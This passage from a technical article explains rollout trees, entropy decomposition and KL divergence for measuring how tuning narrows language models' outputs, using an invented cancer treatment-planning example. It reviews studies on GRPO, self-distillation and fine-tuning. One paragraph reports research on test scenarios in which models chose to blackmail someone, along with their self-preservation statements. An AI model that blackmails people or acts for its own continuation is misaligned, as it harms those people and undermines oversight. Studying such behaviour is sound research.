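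2. Start each rollout at a common root and follow its list one item at a time. If the current node already has a child for the next item, move to that child. Otherwise, create it.
3. At every node the rollout visits, including the root, add one to the count for its policy.
4. Mark each leaf, where a list ends, as guideline-concordant or guideline-discordant.
5. Calculate the statistics for every node.
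6. For the drawing only, merge branches that are rare under both policies into a node labelled "other", showing its total count and how many of its rollouts are discordant.

This gives one tree with two counts at each node. For the invented patient, the first number is the reference policy's count and the second is Q's:

```
All rollouts (40 → 40)
├── Asks about mismatch repair (24 → 4)
│   └── Reply: deficient (24 → 4)
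│       ├── A: pembrolizumab (14 → 3), concordant
│       ├── B: nivolumab plus ipilimumab (6 → 1), concordant
│       └── C: chemotherapy (4 → 0), discordant
└── Does not ask (16 → 36)
    ├── D: FOLFOX plus bevacizumab (10 → 35), discordant
    └── E: FOLFIRI (6 → 1), discordant
```

A shared tree keeps plan C visible even though Q never produced it. If the analyst had built two trees and pruned every branch with a single rollout, plan E would appear for the reference policy but not for Q, and a reader might conclude that Q never recommends FOLFIRI. The analyst prunes the tree after the calculations because merging branches lowers entropy. A branch that could seriously harm a patient should keep its own node, however rare it is.

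Some decisions have no meaningful order. In Chen and colleagues' system, one turn can contain several queries, which the program runs independently. Sorting these queries alphabetically before building the tree prevents false splits. For example, if all 24 rollouts with a request about mismatch repair also had one for the tumour stage, half of them before and half after, leaving the requests unsorted would add 0.42 nats of entropy even though the plans are the same. Order does matter when the reply to one request could influence the next. If the analysis only concerns what information the model had when it chose a treatment, the analyst can list the important items in a fixed order and record whether the model obtained each one. The tree above does this for mismatch repair, so "does not ask" means that the model made no such request at any point before its recommendation.

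Another option is to let paths rejoin. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, built a tool that merges matching words from many outputs into one graph, because a tree can't show outputs returning to the same phrasing after they diverge. But the graph also contains paths that join the beginning of one output to the ending of another, so they draw each real output as a continuous line. For treatment plans, a tree keeps FOLFOX recommendations made with the test result separate from those made without it, and merging them into one node would hide that difference.

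Replies from the environment get their own nodes, between the request and the next decision. In Chen and colleagues' system, a model that requests the mismatch-repair result receives a different item if the record doesn't contain that result. A reply node distinguishes this rollout from one in which the model received the result and ignored it. If the replies are random, as a simulated patient's might be, the entropy at reply nodes comes from the environment and should be reported separately from the policy's entropy.

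Labelling the leaves by hand is slow, but software could help. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converted guideline recommendations into 2,793 small programs that each take a patient's characteristics and return the recommended action. For this patient, a program would need to return both A and B, and the label would also have to depend on what the model asked. A model can also recommend the right action for unsound reasons. On 300 test cases from guidelines held out of training, the paper's larger model chose the right action 68% of the time, but the conditions it stated supported the right action only 59 or 60% of the time, depending on the judge.

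In machine learning, "decision tree" usually means a classifier. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fitted trees that imitate doctors' decisions across many patients, including one that predicted antibiotic prescriptions from the records of 4,222 intensive care patients. These trees split on patient characteristics, such as temperature, to explain why doctors treat patients differently. A rollout tree describes a single patient whose characteristics stay the same, and its splits come from the model's random sampling. It is a tally of what the model did, whereas a fitted classifier is an approximation that can predict the wrong action.

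### Statistics for each branch

Let $n$ be the total number of rollouts for a policy, $n_v$ the number that pass through node $v$, and $d_v$ the number of those that end in a discordant plan. Four statistics describe the node and its children $c$:

- The *branch share* is $q_v = n_v/n$, the fraction of all rollouts that reach the node.
- The *conditional branch probability* is $p(c \mid v) = n_c/n_v$, the fraction of rollouts at the node that continue to child $c$.
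- The *node entropy* is $H_v = -\sum_c p(c \mid v)\ln p(c \mid v)$, the spread of the next decision among rollouts that reach the node.
- The *discordant share below the node* is $d_v/n_v$.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a path gives the branch share at its end. Under the reference policy, 24 of 40 rollouts ask about mismatch repair and 14 of those 24 recommend pembrolizumab, so plan A's share is 0.60 × 0.583 = 0.35.

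The discordant share has a counterpart in *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which defines the value of a reasoning step as the fraction of leaves below it that have a correct answer. *TreeRL* uses reinforcement learning to reward steps whose value is higher than that of the previous step. Comparing a node with its parent is useful here too. Under the reference policy, the discordant share is 50% at the root, but 17% after the model asks about mismatch repair and 100% if it doesn't ask.

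The table shows the tuned and reference policies' values at each node where a policy makes a choice. The change after tuning is the tuned policy's value minus the reference policy's. The "asks" row describes the choice of treatment after the reply.

| Node | Branch share | Node entropy | Share × entropy | Discordant share below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 100% → 100% | 0.673 → 0.325 | 0.673 → 0.325 | 50% → 90% |
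| Asks | 60% → 10% | 0.960 → 0.562 | 0.576 → 0.056 | 17% → 0% |
| Does not ask | 40% → 90% | 0.662 → 0.127 | 0.265 → 0.114 | 100% → 100% |
| Total | | | 1.51 → 0.50 | |

The overall discordant share rises by 40 percentage points even though it doesn't rise within either branch. It rises because more rollouts take the branch where the policy doesn't ask. If Q asked only 10% of the time but otherwise behaved like the reference policy, its discordant share would be 0.1 × 0.167 + 0.9 × 1, or about 92%, slightly worse than the actual 90%. An analyst who looked only at the choice of drug within each branch would miss the increase.

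### How plan entropy splits across the tree

The fourth column adds up to the plan entropy because of a result that Böcherer (2013), in *Rooted Trees with Probabilities Revisited*, presents as the leaf entropy lemma:

$$H = \sum_v q_v H_v,$$

where the sum covers every node with children. The share of a plan is the product of the conditional probabilities on its path, so the negative logarithm of that share is the sum of their negative logarithms. Averaging over all rollouts gives the plan entropy on one side. On the other side, each node contributes its own entropy, weighted by the fraction of rollouts that reach it.

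For the reference policy, the calculation is

$$0.673 + 0.6 \times 0.960 + 0.4 \times 0.662 = 1.51,$$

and for Q it is

$$0.325 + 0.1 \times 0.562 + 0.9 \times 0.127 = 0.50.$$

The root's contribution falls by 0.35 nats, the "asks" node's by 0.52 and the "does not ask" node's by 0.15. Most of the fall at the "asks" node occurs because fewer rollouts reach it, rather than because training narrowed the choice of treatment there. If Q had kept the reference policy's full range of treatments at that node, the node's contribution would still have fallen by 0.48, from 0.576 to 0.1 × 0.960 = 0.096.

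Entropy can also miss a change completely. If training moved the share of rollouts that ask from 60% to 40%, the entropy at the root would be the same as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tuned policy from the reference policy does register this change, and Böcherer shows that it splits across the tree in the same way:

$$D = \sum_v q_v^{\text{tuned}} \sum_c p_{\text{tuned}}(c \mid v)\ln\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(c \mid v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c \mid v)}.$$

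For Q, the total is 0.89 nats. The decision whether to ask about mismatch repair contributes the most, 0.55 nats or 62%, because Q asks in 10% of rollouts instead of 60%. The choice of chemotherapy after not asking contributes 0.32, because FOLFOX plus bevacizumab rose from 63% to 97% of that branch. The choice of treatment after asking contributes 0.02. The tree also distinguishes Q from P, which asks in 95% of rollouts.

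Another advantage of the divergence is that random replies from the environment add nothing to it if both policies face the same environment, because the reply probabilities after the same history are then equal. However, the formula gives an infinite result if the tuned policy takes a branch that the reference policy never took in the sample. The analyst can avoid this by drawing more reference rollouts, or by adding a small constant to every count and reporting that constant with the result.

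### Sampling onward from a fixed opening

Q asks about mismatch repair in only four of its rollouts, which is too few to tell how often it recommends chemotherapy after learning that the tumour is mismatch repair deficient. Getting 200 rollouts that include the question would take about 2,000 ordinary rollouts. It takes less compute to keep the opening of a rollout in which Q asks, up to and including the reply, and have the policy generate the rest several times.

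Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Thought Branches* to study test scenarios in which models could blackmail someone. They kept a model's reasoning up to a chosen sentence and generated 100 continuations from there. They also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts had effects close to zero. Sentences that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. To learn how Q behaves after asking about mismatch repair, the analyst should therefore use openings that Q wrote.

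Supplying a fixed opening may not determine the decision it was meant to fix. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, supplied different openings, and sampled 200 stories for each. After an opening about the nurse and "his partner", judges scored 87% of the stories as having a male nurse, but some stories introduced a new man and made the nurse a woman. Continuations therefore need the same coding as ordinary rollouts. Such percentages are also measured only on stories with a supplied opening, so they don't show how often Claude would have written that opening itself.

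To estimate a plan's share of all rollouts, the analyst has to weight the continuations by the branch's share:

$$\hat s(\text{plan}) = \sum_v q_v\, \hat p(\text{plan} \mid v),$$

where the sum covers a set of branches that don't overlap and together include every rollout. Suppose Q asks about mismatch repair in 40 of 400 ordinary rollouts. The analyst continues each of the 40 openings five times, and 6 of the 200 continuations recommend chemotherapy. Plan C then has an estimated share of 3% within the branch and 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.3%, overall. Pooling the 400 rollouts with the 200 continuations would be a mistake, because Q would then appear to ask 40% of the time instead of 10%. Trees built for training can have this problem too. Hou and colleagues restart generation at uncertain tokens, so the number of leaves in a branch partly reflects where their search restarted.

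If the branch shares are known exactly, the variance of the estimate is

$$\sum_v \frac{q_v^2\, p_v(1-p_v)}{S_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the plan's probability within branch $v$ and $S_v$ the number of continuations. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, use this formula with the same number of continuations for each branch. For plan C, it gives a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. Estimating the branch share from 400 rollouts raises this to 0.13, and estimating it from only the original forty raises it to 0.19. With forty rollouts, more than half the variance comes from uncertainty about how often Q asks, so extra continuations would soon stop helping.

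These calculations treat the continuations as independent, but continuations of the same opening tend to resemble each other. Forty openings with five continuations each are therefore better than four openings with fifty each, although both give 200 continuations. A bootstrap should resample whole openings with all their continuations.

The case where the model doesn't ask is harder to study, because the model may still ask on a later turn. Macar and colleagues faced a similar problem when they removed a sentence and the model later expressed the same idea. They regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared, and used the number of attempts as a measure of the idea's *resilience*. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, while important planning statements took more. For treatment plans, the analyst can discard continuations in which the model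 asks the question later, and report how many there were.

A separate experiment would add the question to rollouts in which Q would have skipped it, to test whether asking would be enough to correct the treatment. Its results shouldn't go into the branch statistics, because Q might ask mainly when its earlier reasoning already favours immunotherapy.

### Token-level versions of the tree

The same ideas apply to individual tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) start with one complete response. At each position, they substitute each reasonably likely alternative token, generate many continuations and extract the final answers, which they weight by the token's probability. A *forking token* is one whose replacement greatly changes the distribution of answers.

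They applied this analysis to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. For one question, the model's most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where the distribution suddenly shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at unremarkable tokens such as punctuation marks. A treatment plan could similarly depend on an ordinary word that comes before the first decision in the coded tree.

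This analysis needs a lot of sampling. *Forking Fast* used 1.77 billion tokens to study 100 multiple-choice questions with two small models. Random fluctuations looked much like real forks with 20 continuations per position, but with 1,000 the curves were smooth except at a few sharp changes. Checking fewer positions reduces the sampling needed but can miss a fork. With 30 continuations, the average error near forks more than doubled when the spacing between checked positions increased from 4 tokens to 16. Smoothing between forks considerably reduced the sampling needed, although it didn't help at the largest forks.

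Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, summarise the whole token tree with a *branching factor*:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(\text{text})}{N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. It is the effective number of choices per token. Models that had undergone alignment training, which can include both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was sometimes larger at the start of an answer, where the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2.

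Supervised fine-tuning sometimes reduced the branching factor more than reinforcement learning did. In one series of models that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, then reduced it only to 2.17. Someone who compared only the base model with the final model could therefore attribute to reinforcement learning a loss that mostly happened earlier.

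Like average token entropy, the branching factor mostly reflects wording. For a 300-token letter with a branching factor of 1.200, narrowing the distribution over plans from the reference policy's to Q's would lower the factor only to 1.196.

Yang and colleagues also found that unexpected feedback from an environment raised the branching factor of the next step, though by less in heavily aligned models. An unusual test result might similarly make the policy's choice of treatment more varied, which is another reason to measure entropy separately after each reply.

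In another experiment, they restarted generation partway through a model's answers, and accuracy fell substantially, which they interpret as evidence that the model had committed to a path. But if the openings are a random sample of the model's own outputs and the sampler settings are the same, the completed texts have the same distribution as ordinary outputs, so restarting alone can't lower average accuracy. The drop must have some other cause, such as a difference in settings or in how the openings were selected. Resampling treatment plans can be checked by the same reasoning, since continuing a random sample of openings from all branches should reproduce the original plan shares, apart from sampling error.

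Token uncertainty also doesn't reliably show where a plan is decided. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) argues that it mainly reflects freedom of wording. A model may be uncertain between two phrases with the same meaning, or completely confident while writing a step that changes the answer. The paper proposes interrupting the model at many points, asking for its final answer each time, and looking for places where the distribution of answers shifts.

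In one example, a model solved a competition mathematics problem, and 16 continuations from each of 128 points in the solution showed how its chance of success changed. The answer probe and token uncertainty were each used to choose ten points. The changes in success probability added up to 1.56 at the answer probe's points and 0.44 at those chosen by token uncertainty, six of which came where success was already certain. This is a single example, but a signal based on changes in the model's answer also ranked first in all eight combinations of model and benchmark that the paper tested. Token uncertainty still has some value, since Hou and colleagues' method did better when it restarted at uncertain tokens than at random ones.

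For treatment planning, the analyst could interrupt each rollout after every turn and ask which treatment Q recommends. If Q answers "chemotherapy" before it has requested any information, its later questions may have little influence on the plan. Interrupting might change the answer, so the analyst should compare these early answers with the treatments Q recommends when the rollouts continue uninterrupted.

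### Small counts, coding choices and misleading drawings

The number of rollouts reaching each node shrinks quickly further down a tree. The fall in asking from 60% to 10% is well supported, with a 95% interval of about 32 to 68 percentage points for the difference. The apparent improvement after Q asks is poorly supported because it rests on only four rollouts. The discordant share there fell from 17% to 0%, but if the true rate were still 17%, four rollouts would contain no discordant plan 48% of the time. The small-sample bias in entropy also matters most at such nodes. With three possible treatments and four rollouts, the entropy estimate is too low by about 0.25 nats, which is large compared with the measured 0.56 nats.

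A large tree also has many nodes to compare, and some will appear to change by chance. The analyst can name the important decisions in advance, or use half the rollouts to find changes and the other half to test them.

The order of decisions in the tree affects where a change appears. If the invented tree split first by drug class and then by whether the model asked, Q's total divergence would still be 0.89 nats. But 41% of it would appear at the choice between immunotherapy and chemotherapy, and nearly all the rest among the chemotherapy plans, so the failure to ask would no longer stand out. When the order in which the model makes decisions is clear, using that order in the tree avoids this problem. The tree still shows only where behaviour changed, not which part of the reward caused it.

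A drawing can make weak evidence look solid, because a branch with three of four rollouts may look the same as one with 300 of 400, especially if line thickness shows conditional probability. Printing the counts and an interval beside each important branch prevents this. For Q's choice of pembrolizumab after asking, the 95% interval is 19% to 99%.

A drawing also works better for some tasks than for others. Reif and colleagues tested their merged-word graph against a plain list of outputs. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more diverse, but 10 points more accurate with the list when identifying specific differences between two sets. The outputs were short descriptions of fantasy creatures and places, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to treatment plans. Still, a drawing of a rollout tree should come with a table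 of its branches and links to the rollouts at each node, so that a clinician can read what the model wrote.

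## What experiments have found about tuned models

Most experiments on diversity loss use mathematics problems, stories or puzzles instead of treatment plans. Some count distinct answers or solution routes, which resemble plans. Others measure wording or how predictable each token is, and these measures can move in the opposite direction from those counts.

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Skobelev and colleagues report that the study found this training made summaries of the same text less varied and summaries of different texts more alike, but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following.

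### Distinct answers to mathematics problems

Rath and colleagues compared two ways of training the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 1,500 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. One was GRPO without a KL penalty. The other was *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, in which the model writes eight solutions to a problem and then learns to imitate the shortest correct one. They ran each method three times and sampled 32 solutions to each of 100 new problems.

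| Measure | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distinct answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Change in answer entropy (nats) | −0.164 | +0.091 |
| Change in token entropy (nats) | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| pass@1 after training | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| pass@8 after training | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| pass@32 after training | 0.969 | 0.972 |

The three diversity measures fell in every GRPO run and rose in every fine-tuning run, but pass@8 and pass@32 were almost the same for both methods.

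Most of the drop in distinct answers comes from higher accuracy. Each problem has one right answer, so any other distinct answers are wrong. GRPO raised pass@1 by about 0.05, which removes about 1.6 wrong answers from 32 samples. There were about three quarters as many distinct wrong answers as total wrong answers, so higher accuracy alone would remove roughly 1.2 distinct answers, close to the measured drop of 1.30.

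Rath and colleagues controlled for this by comparing exactly four wrong answers per problem. On average, 3.49 of the four were different with GRPO and 3.59 with fine-tuning, so GRPO's mistakes were slightly less varied, by under 3%.

Among correct solutions, where the number of mistakes can't affect the result, the share of unique three-word sequences was 0.436 for GRPO and 0.512 for fine-tuning, a gap of 15%. GRPO's correct solutions were longer, at 296 tokens against 273, but cutting all solutions to the same length reduced the gap only to 14%. Because this measure reflects wording, the gap doesn't show that GRPO abandoned any method of solving the problems. The comparison also covers only two runs per method, because a logging fault overwrote the first run's solutions.

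The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on correct solutions and favours short ones, so it differs from GRPO in several ways. Adding a KL penalty to the fine-tuning gave similar results, but the study didn't test GRPO with one.

Song and colleagues tracked the loss of distinct answers during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, counting mathematically equivalent answers as the same. For comparison, they drew as many samples from each untrained model as the training run had used. The models in training solved problems faster at first, but the untrained models eventually solved more.

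The models in training also gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved problems. Higher accuracy can't directly explain this decrease, so it is stronger evidence of narrowing than the raw count in Rath and colleagues' experiment. However, the trained and untrained models left different sets of problems unsolved, which may account for some of the difference.

Song and colleagues tested two main ways to restore variety. The first added a bonus for answers that the model had rarely given to the same problem earlier in training. The bonus for an answer seen $N$ times was $\sqrt{1/N}$, minus a constant in the version that worked best. The second penalized repetition within a group by lowering a rollout's advantage in proportion to the number of other rollouts with the same answer.

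Eight samples on an unsolved problem contained an average of 5.4 distinct answers with the repetition penalty and 4.8 with plain GRPO. On solved problems, both methods averaged 2.3. The penalty therefore mainly increased the variety of unsuccessful guesses, which can help a model find an answer but isn't the same as preserving several good plans.

The table shows test results at the end of training, and the pass@32 of plain GRPO at its best checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). DAPO is the harder of the two training sets.

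| Model and training data | pass@1: GRPO → with penalty | pass@32: GRPO → with penalty | pass@32: GRPO's best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 0.215 → 0.238 | 0.395 → 0.426 | 0.465 |
| Llama, DAPO | 0.196 → 0.227 | 0.362 → 0.410 | 0.474 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.381 → 0.382 | 0.593 → 0.610 | 0.634 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 0.399 → 0.412 | 0.580 → 0.594 | 0.627 |

The penalty didn't reduce final accuracy, and pass@32 rose in all four settings. But plain GRPO had reached an even higher pass@32 earlier in training, with a pass@1 within 0.01 of the penalty's final value. Stopping earlier might therefore work as well as the penalty. If the checkpoint was chosen using the same test problems, the comparison is somewhat biased toward early stopping, because the best of many checkpoints will look good partly by luck.

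The bonus for rare answers gave the highest peak pass@1 in all four settings. In one of them, Llama trained on DAPO, the best checkpoint's pass@32 was lower than with plain GRPO (0.448 versus 0.474).

Neither method would transfer directly to treatment planning. A penalty for repetition would also discourage a policy from recommending the right plan every time.

### Loss of variety during supervised tuning

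Narrowing can begin before reinforcement learning. Springer and colleagues compared released base models, which had only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family and from 1 to 70 billion in the Llama 3 family. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". The researchers labeled attributes of the stories, such as location and genre, and measured diversity by the entropy of those labels.

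The variety of stories increased with model size in base models but generally decreased with size in tuned models. Asking a tuned model for several different stories in one reply increased variety, but not to the level of base models. In the Llama family, it also removed most of the decline with size. Developers usually tune released models in several stages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each stage.

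Springer and colleagues pretrained and tuned their own models to study supervised fine-tuning alone. They also tested a remedy called *annotation-anchored training*. During pretraining, the model learns to write short tags, such as a topic or location, before each passage. During fine-tuning, it sees tags for each response, but almost none of its errors in predicting them count toward the training loss. In use, the model writes tags first and then a response that fits them. The method is meant to let fine-tuning change how the model writes without making its choice of content less varied.

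| Story entropy | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy by 1.38, 1.83 and 1.68, from the smallest model to the largest, so the drop didn't grow steadily with size in these small models. The released models are better evidence for a trend because they cover a much wider range of sizes.

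Anchoring had little effect on accuracy. The largest anchored model averaged 62.3% on nine reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary one. At 1 billion parameters the anchored model was 1.1 percentage points worse, and at 0.6 billion it was 1.4 points better. The main drawback is that a developer has to add tags to the pretraining data. When the 1-billion-parameter model learned tags only during fine-tuning, its entropy reached just 7.06. The model also has to write the tags when it answers. Without them, the largest model's entropy fell to 7.01, close to the result of ordinary fine-tuning.

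Keeping the base model's range of content is a reasonable goal for stories. But a treatment planner trained to preserve that range could keep outdated plans that the base model learned from old documents.

A tuned model's variety can be compared with the variety in people's answers. Skobelev and colleagues did this for four small instruction-tuned models, using three opinion surveys. For three of the models, two answers from the model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two answers from people in the same demographic group. Fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 survey answers brought all four models within 10% of the human match rate, but fine-tuning on fewer could move a model further from it. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to the human rate, rose to 2.2 times that rate on one survey before coming back down.

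Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did. The measure compares the structure of programs after removing comments, formatting and names, so it is closer to a comparison of plans than of wording. But the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be syntactically valid Python. Some of the models' extra variety may therefore have been mistakes, like the reference policy's three discordant plans for the invented patient.

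### Routes through a graph and self-distillation

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to counting plans, in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to find a path through a graph with four branches, two of which lead to a target. Every branch has a theme, such as birds or fruit, so the names in an answer show which route it takes. In training, some valid routes were shorter and easier than others.

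In one experiment, researchers sampled 64 paths for each test graph and counted the different themes. Training with GRPO produced relatively few themes, and adding a reward for using different themes from the other rollouts in the group increased the number. That reward also improved results on test graphs where one set of routes was blocked, so the added variety was useful. The theme count includes invalid paths, so a fall in the count could partly reflect fewer mistakes. The blocked-graph results avoid this problem because success requires a valid path.

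Nicolicioiu and colleagues added the diversity reward to the reward for a correct path, so an invalid path could still earn the diversity reward. In treatment planning, the same design could reward a discordant plan for being unusual. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplies the two rewards instead, so an answer that scores zero for quality gets no reward for diversity.

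They mainly studied *self-distillation*, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The teacher has a correct solution in its prompt, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Self-distillation produced the fewest themes of the methods they tested. It did well on ordinary graphs but failed almost completely on the blocked ones.

The teacher tends to favour solutions that resemble its example. Suppose a model chooses between two correct routes, taking A 70% of the time and B 30%. With an example of A in the prompt, it takes A 85% of the time, and with an example of B, 35%. If the examples come from the model's own answers and there is no KL penalty, the optimal student under this training objective takes A 74% of the time. In practice the teacher changes along with the student, so the shift can repeat. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty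 would keep the 70 to 30 split at the optimum if both routes earned the same reward.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues used correct paths from models trained with the diversity reward as the teacher's examples. The students still used few routes, however varied the examples were.

They also tested self-distillation on multiple-choice science questions. The table gives averages over four subjects.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
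|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation gave better single answers than GRPO but gained less from repeated attempts. This is weaker evidence about reasoning than the graph results, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing. A model that picks the right option only 10% of the time has an 81% chance of being right at least once in sixteen attempts. GRPO's higher pass@16 could therefore partly reflect guesses that vary between attempts.

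Rath and colleagues ran self-distillation once in their arithmetic experiment, and it barely changed the model. The number of distinct answers fell by 0.34 per problem and pass@1 rose from 0.593 to 0.599. A single run with so little learning can't show whether self-distillation preserves diversity on those problems.

### Why higher token entropy need not mean more answers

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the clearest results in the opposite direction in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They trained two models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and measured token entropy in nats.

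| Model | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.378 | 0.401 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 0.100 | 0.291 | 0.099 |

GRPO raised entropy in both models, but this doesn't show that their answers became more varied. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B wrote much longer solutions with more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". Tokens of this kind averaged an entropy of 1.34 in the DeepSeek model before training, compared with 0.385 for all tokens. A model can use many such expressions and still reach the same answer every time.

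The expressions of doubt seem to help with the mathematics. When Kim and colleagues penalised them during GRPO training, the DeepSeek model's solutions became shorter and less accurate. A rise in token entropy can therefore be a sign of better reasoning, even if it is a poor measure of the number of plans.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that token entropy is a poor measure of how varied a model's answers are. On science questions, self-distillation led to higher token entropy than GRPO but lower pass@16. On graphs, token entropy did not distinguish plain GRPO from GRPO with a diversity reward, even though the version with the reward used more routes.

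Cheng and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three models on four tasks. The branching factor, or effective number of choices per token, fell by 6% to 82% in all twelve comparisons. But for one model's stories, the entropy of the complete text rose by 29%. Tuned models generally wrote longer texts, and small amounts of uncertainty add up over a long story.

One study found that token entropy tracks diversity of meaning more closely after tuning. It measured that diversity by the average embedding distance between outputs. In its statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in token entropy raised predicted diversity by 0.69 on a logit scale for base models and by 2.01 for tuned ones.

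The equation has a steeper slope for tuned models, but it also subtracts 0.325 from their predicted diversity. Leaving aside the separate terms for length, it predicts more diversity for a tuned model than for a base model with the same token entropy only if that entropy is at least 0.25 standard deviations above the average. The branching factors imply that the tuned models were below this point on average in all twelve cases, so the equation predicts less diversity for them than for base models with the same entropy, despite the steeper slope.

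### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

Loss of diversity also matters in a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. The base models could already plausibly produce the trained models' reasoning, and the set of problems a model could solve often shrank as training continued. Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. By contrast, distillation from another model could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

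Some later results fit this account. Rath and colleagues tested their arithmetic models on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, a more advanced benchmark. The starting model did better than every trained version at every number of attempts. The GRPO model trailed it by 0.7 percentage points with one attempt and 3.7 with sixteen, although neither difference was statistically clear. The model trained with rejection-sampling fine-tuning was clearly worse than the starting model with up to four attempts. On easier MATH-500 problems, GRPO raised pass@1 by about 3 percentage points, so its benefits carried over to problems outside the training set.

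Others dispute the general conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base version can do when a curriculum controls the order or difficulty of the training problems. Song and colleagues trained Llama on 996 problems that it had failed in all 512 attempts before training. Their exploration methods solved more of these problems than plain GRPO did, but training on these problems did not meaningfully improve results on other test problems.

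Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a base model finds a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts on average. In 512 attempts, it would have only a 5% chance of finding one. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the model can now solve the problem for practical purposes, but training has only made an existing solution more common. When a base model fails all 512 attempts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.6%.

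Comparisons that allow many attempts can also overstate what the base model can do. If only the final answer is graded, a correct number reached through faulty reasoning counts as a solution, and this is more likely to happen at least once in hundreds of attempts. The experiments here that did their own reinforcement learning also used relatively small models, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit on what longer training of much larger models can achieve.

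In treatment planning, making a model more reliable can matter as much as giving it a new ability. If the reference policy produced an immunotherapy plan for the invented patient only once in 10,000 rollouts, training that made this plan common would be valuable even though the plan isn't new.

### What explains the disagreements

The results look more consistent when the content of outputs is considered separately from their tokens and wording. Each table row describes the first option in the comparison relative to the second.

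| Study | Comparison | Answers, routes or content | Tokens or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rath and colleagues | GRPO with starting model | Fewer distinct answers, mostly because fewer were wrong | Lower token entropy |
| Song and colleagues | GRPO with starting model | Fewer distinct answers, including on unsolved problems | No comparison |
| Springer and colleagues | Tuned models with base models | Less varied stories | No comparison |
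| Kim and colleagues | GRPO with starting model | No comparison | Higher token entropy |
| Nicolicioiu and colleagues, graphs | Self-distillation with GRPO | Fewer routes | Lower token entropy |
| Nicolicioiu and colleagues, science | Self-distillation with GRPO | Lower pass@16 | Higher token entropy |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tuned models with base models | Lower diversity at average token entropy | Lower token entropy |
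| Skobelev and colleagues | Tuned models with people | Survey answers mostly less varied; programs less or more varied | No comparison |

Variety of content fell in the comparisons with a starting model, a base model or GRPO, while token entropy rose in some and fell in others. The main exception is the comparison with people, which does not measure how tuning changed the model. A tuned model can be more varied than people and still be less varied than it was before tuning.

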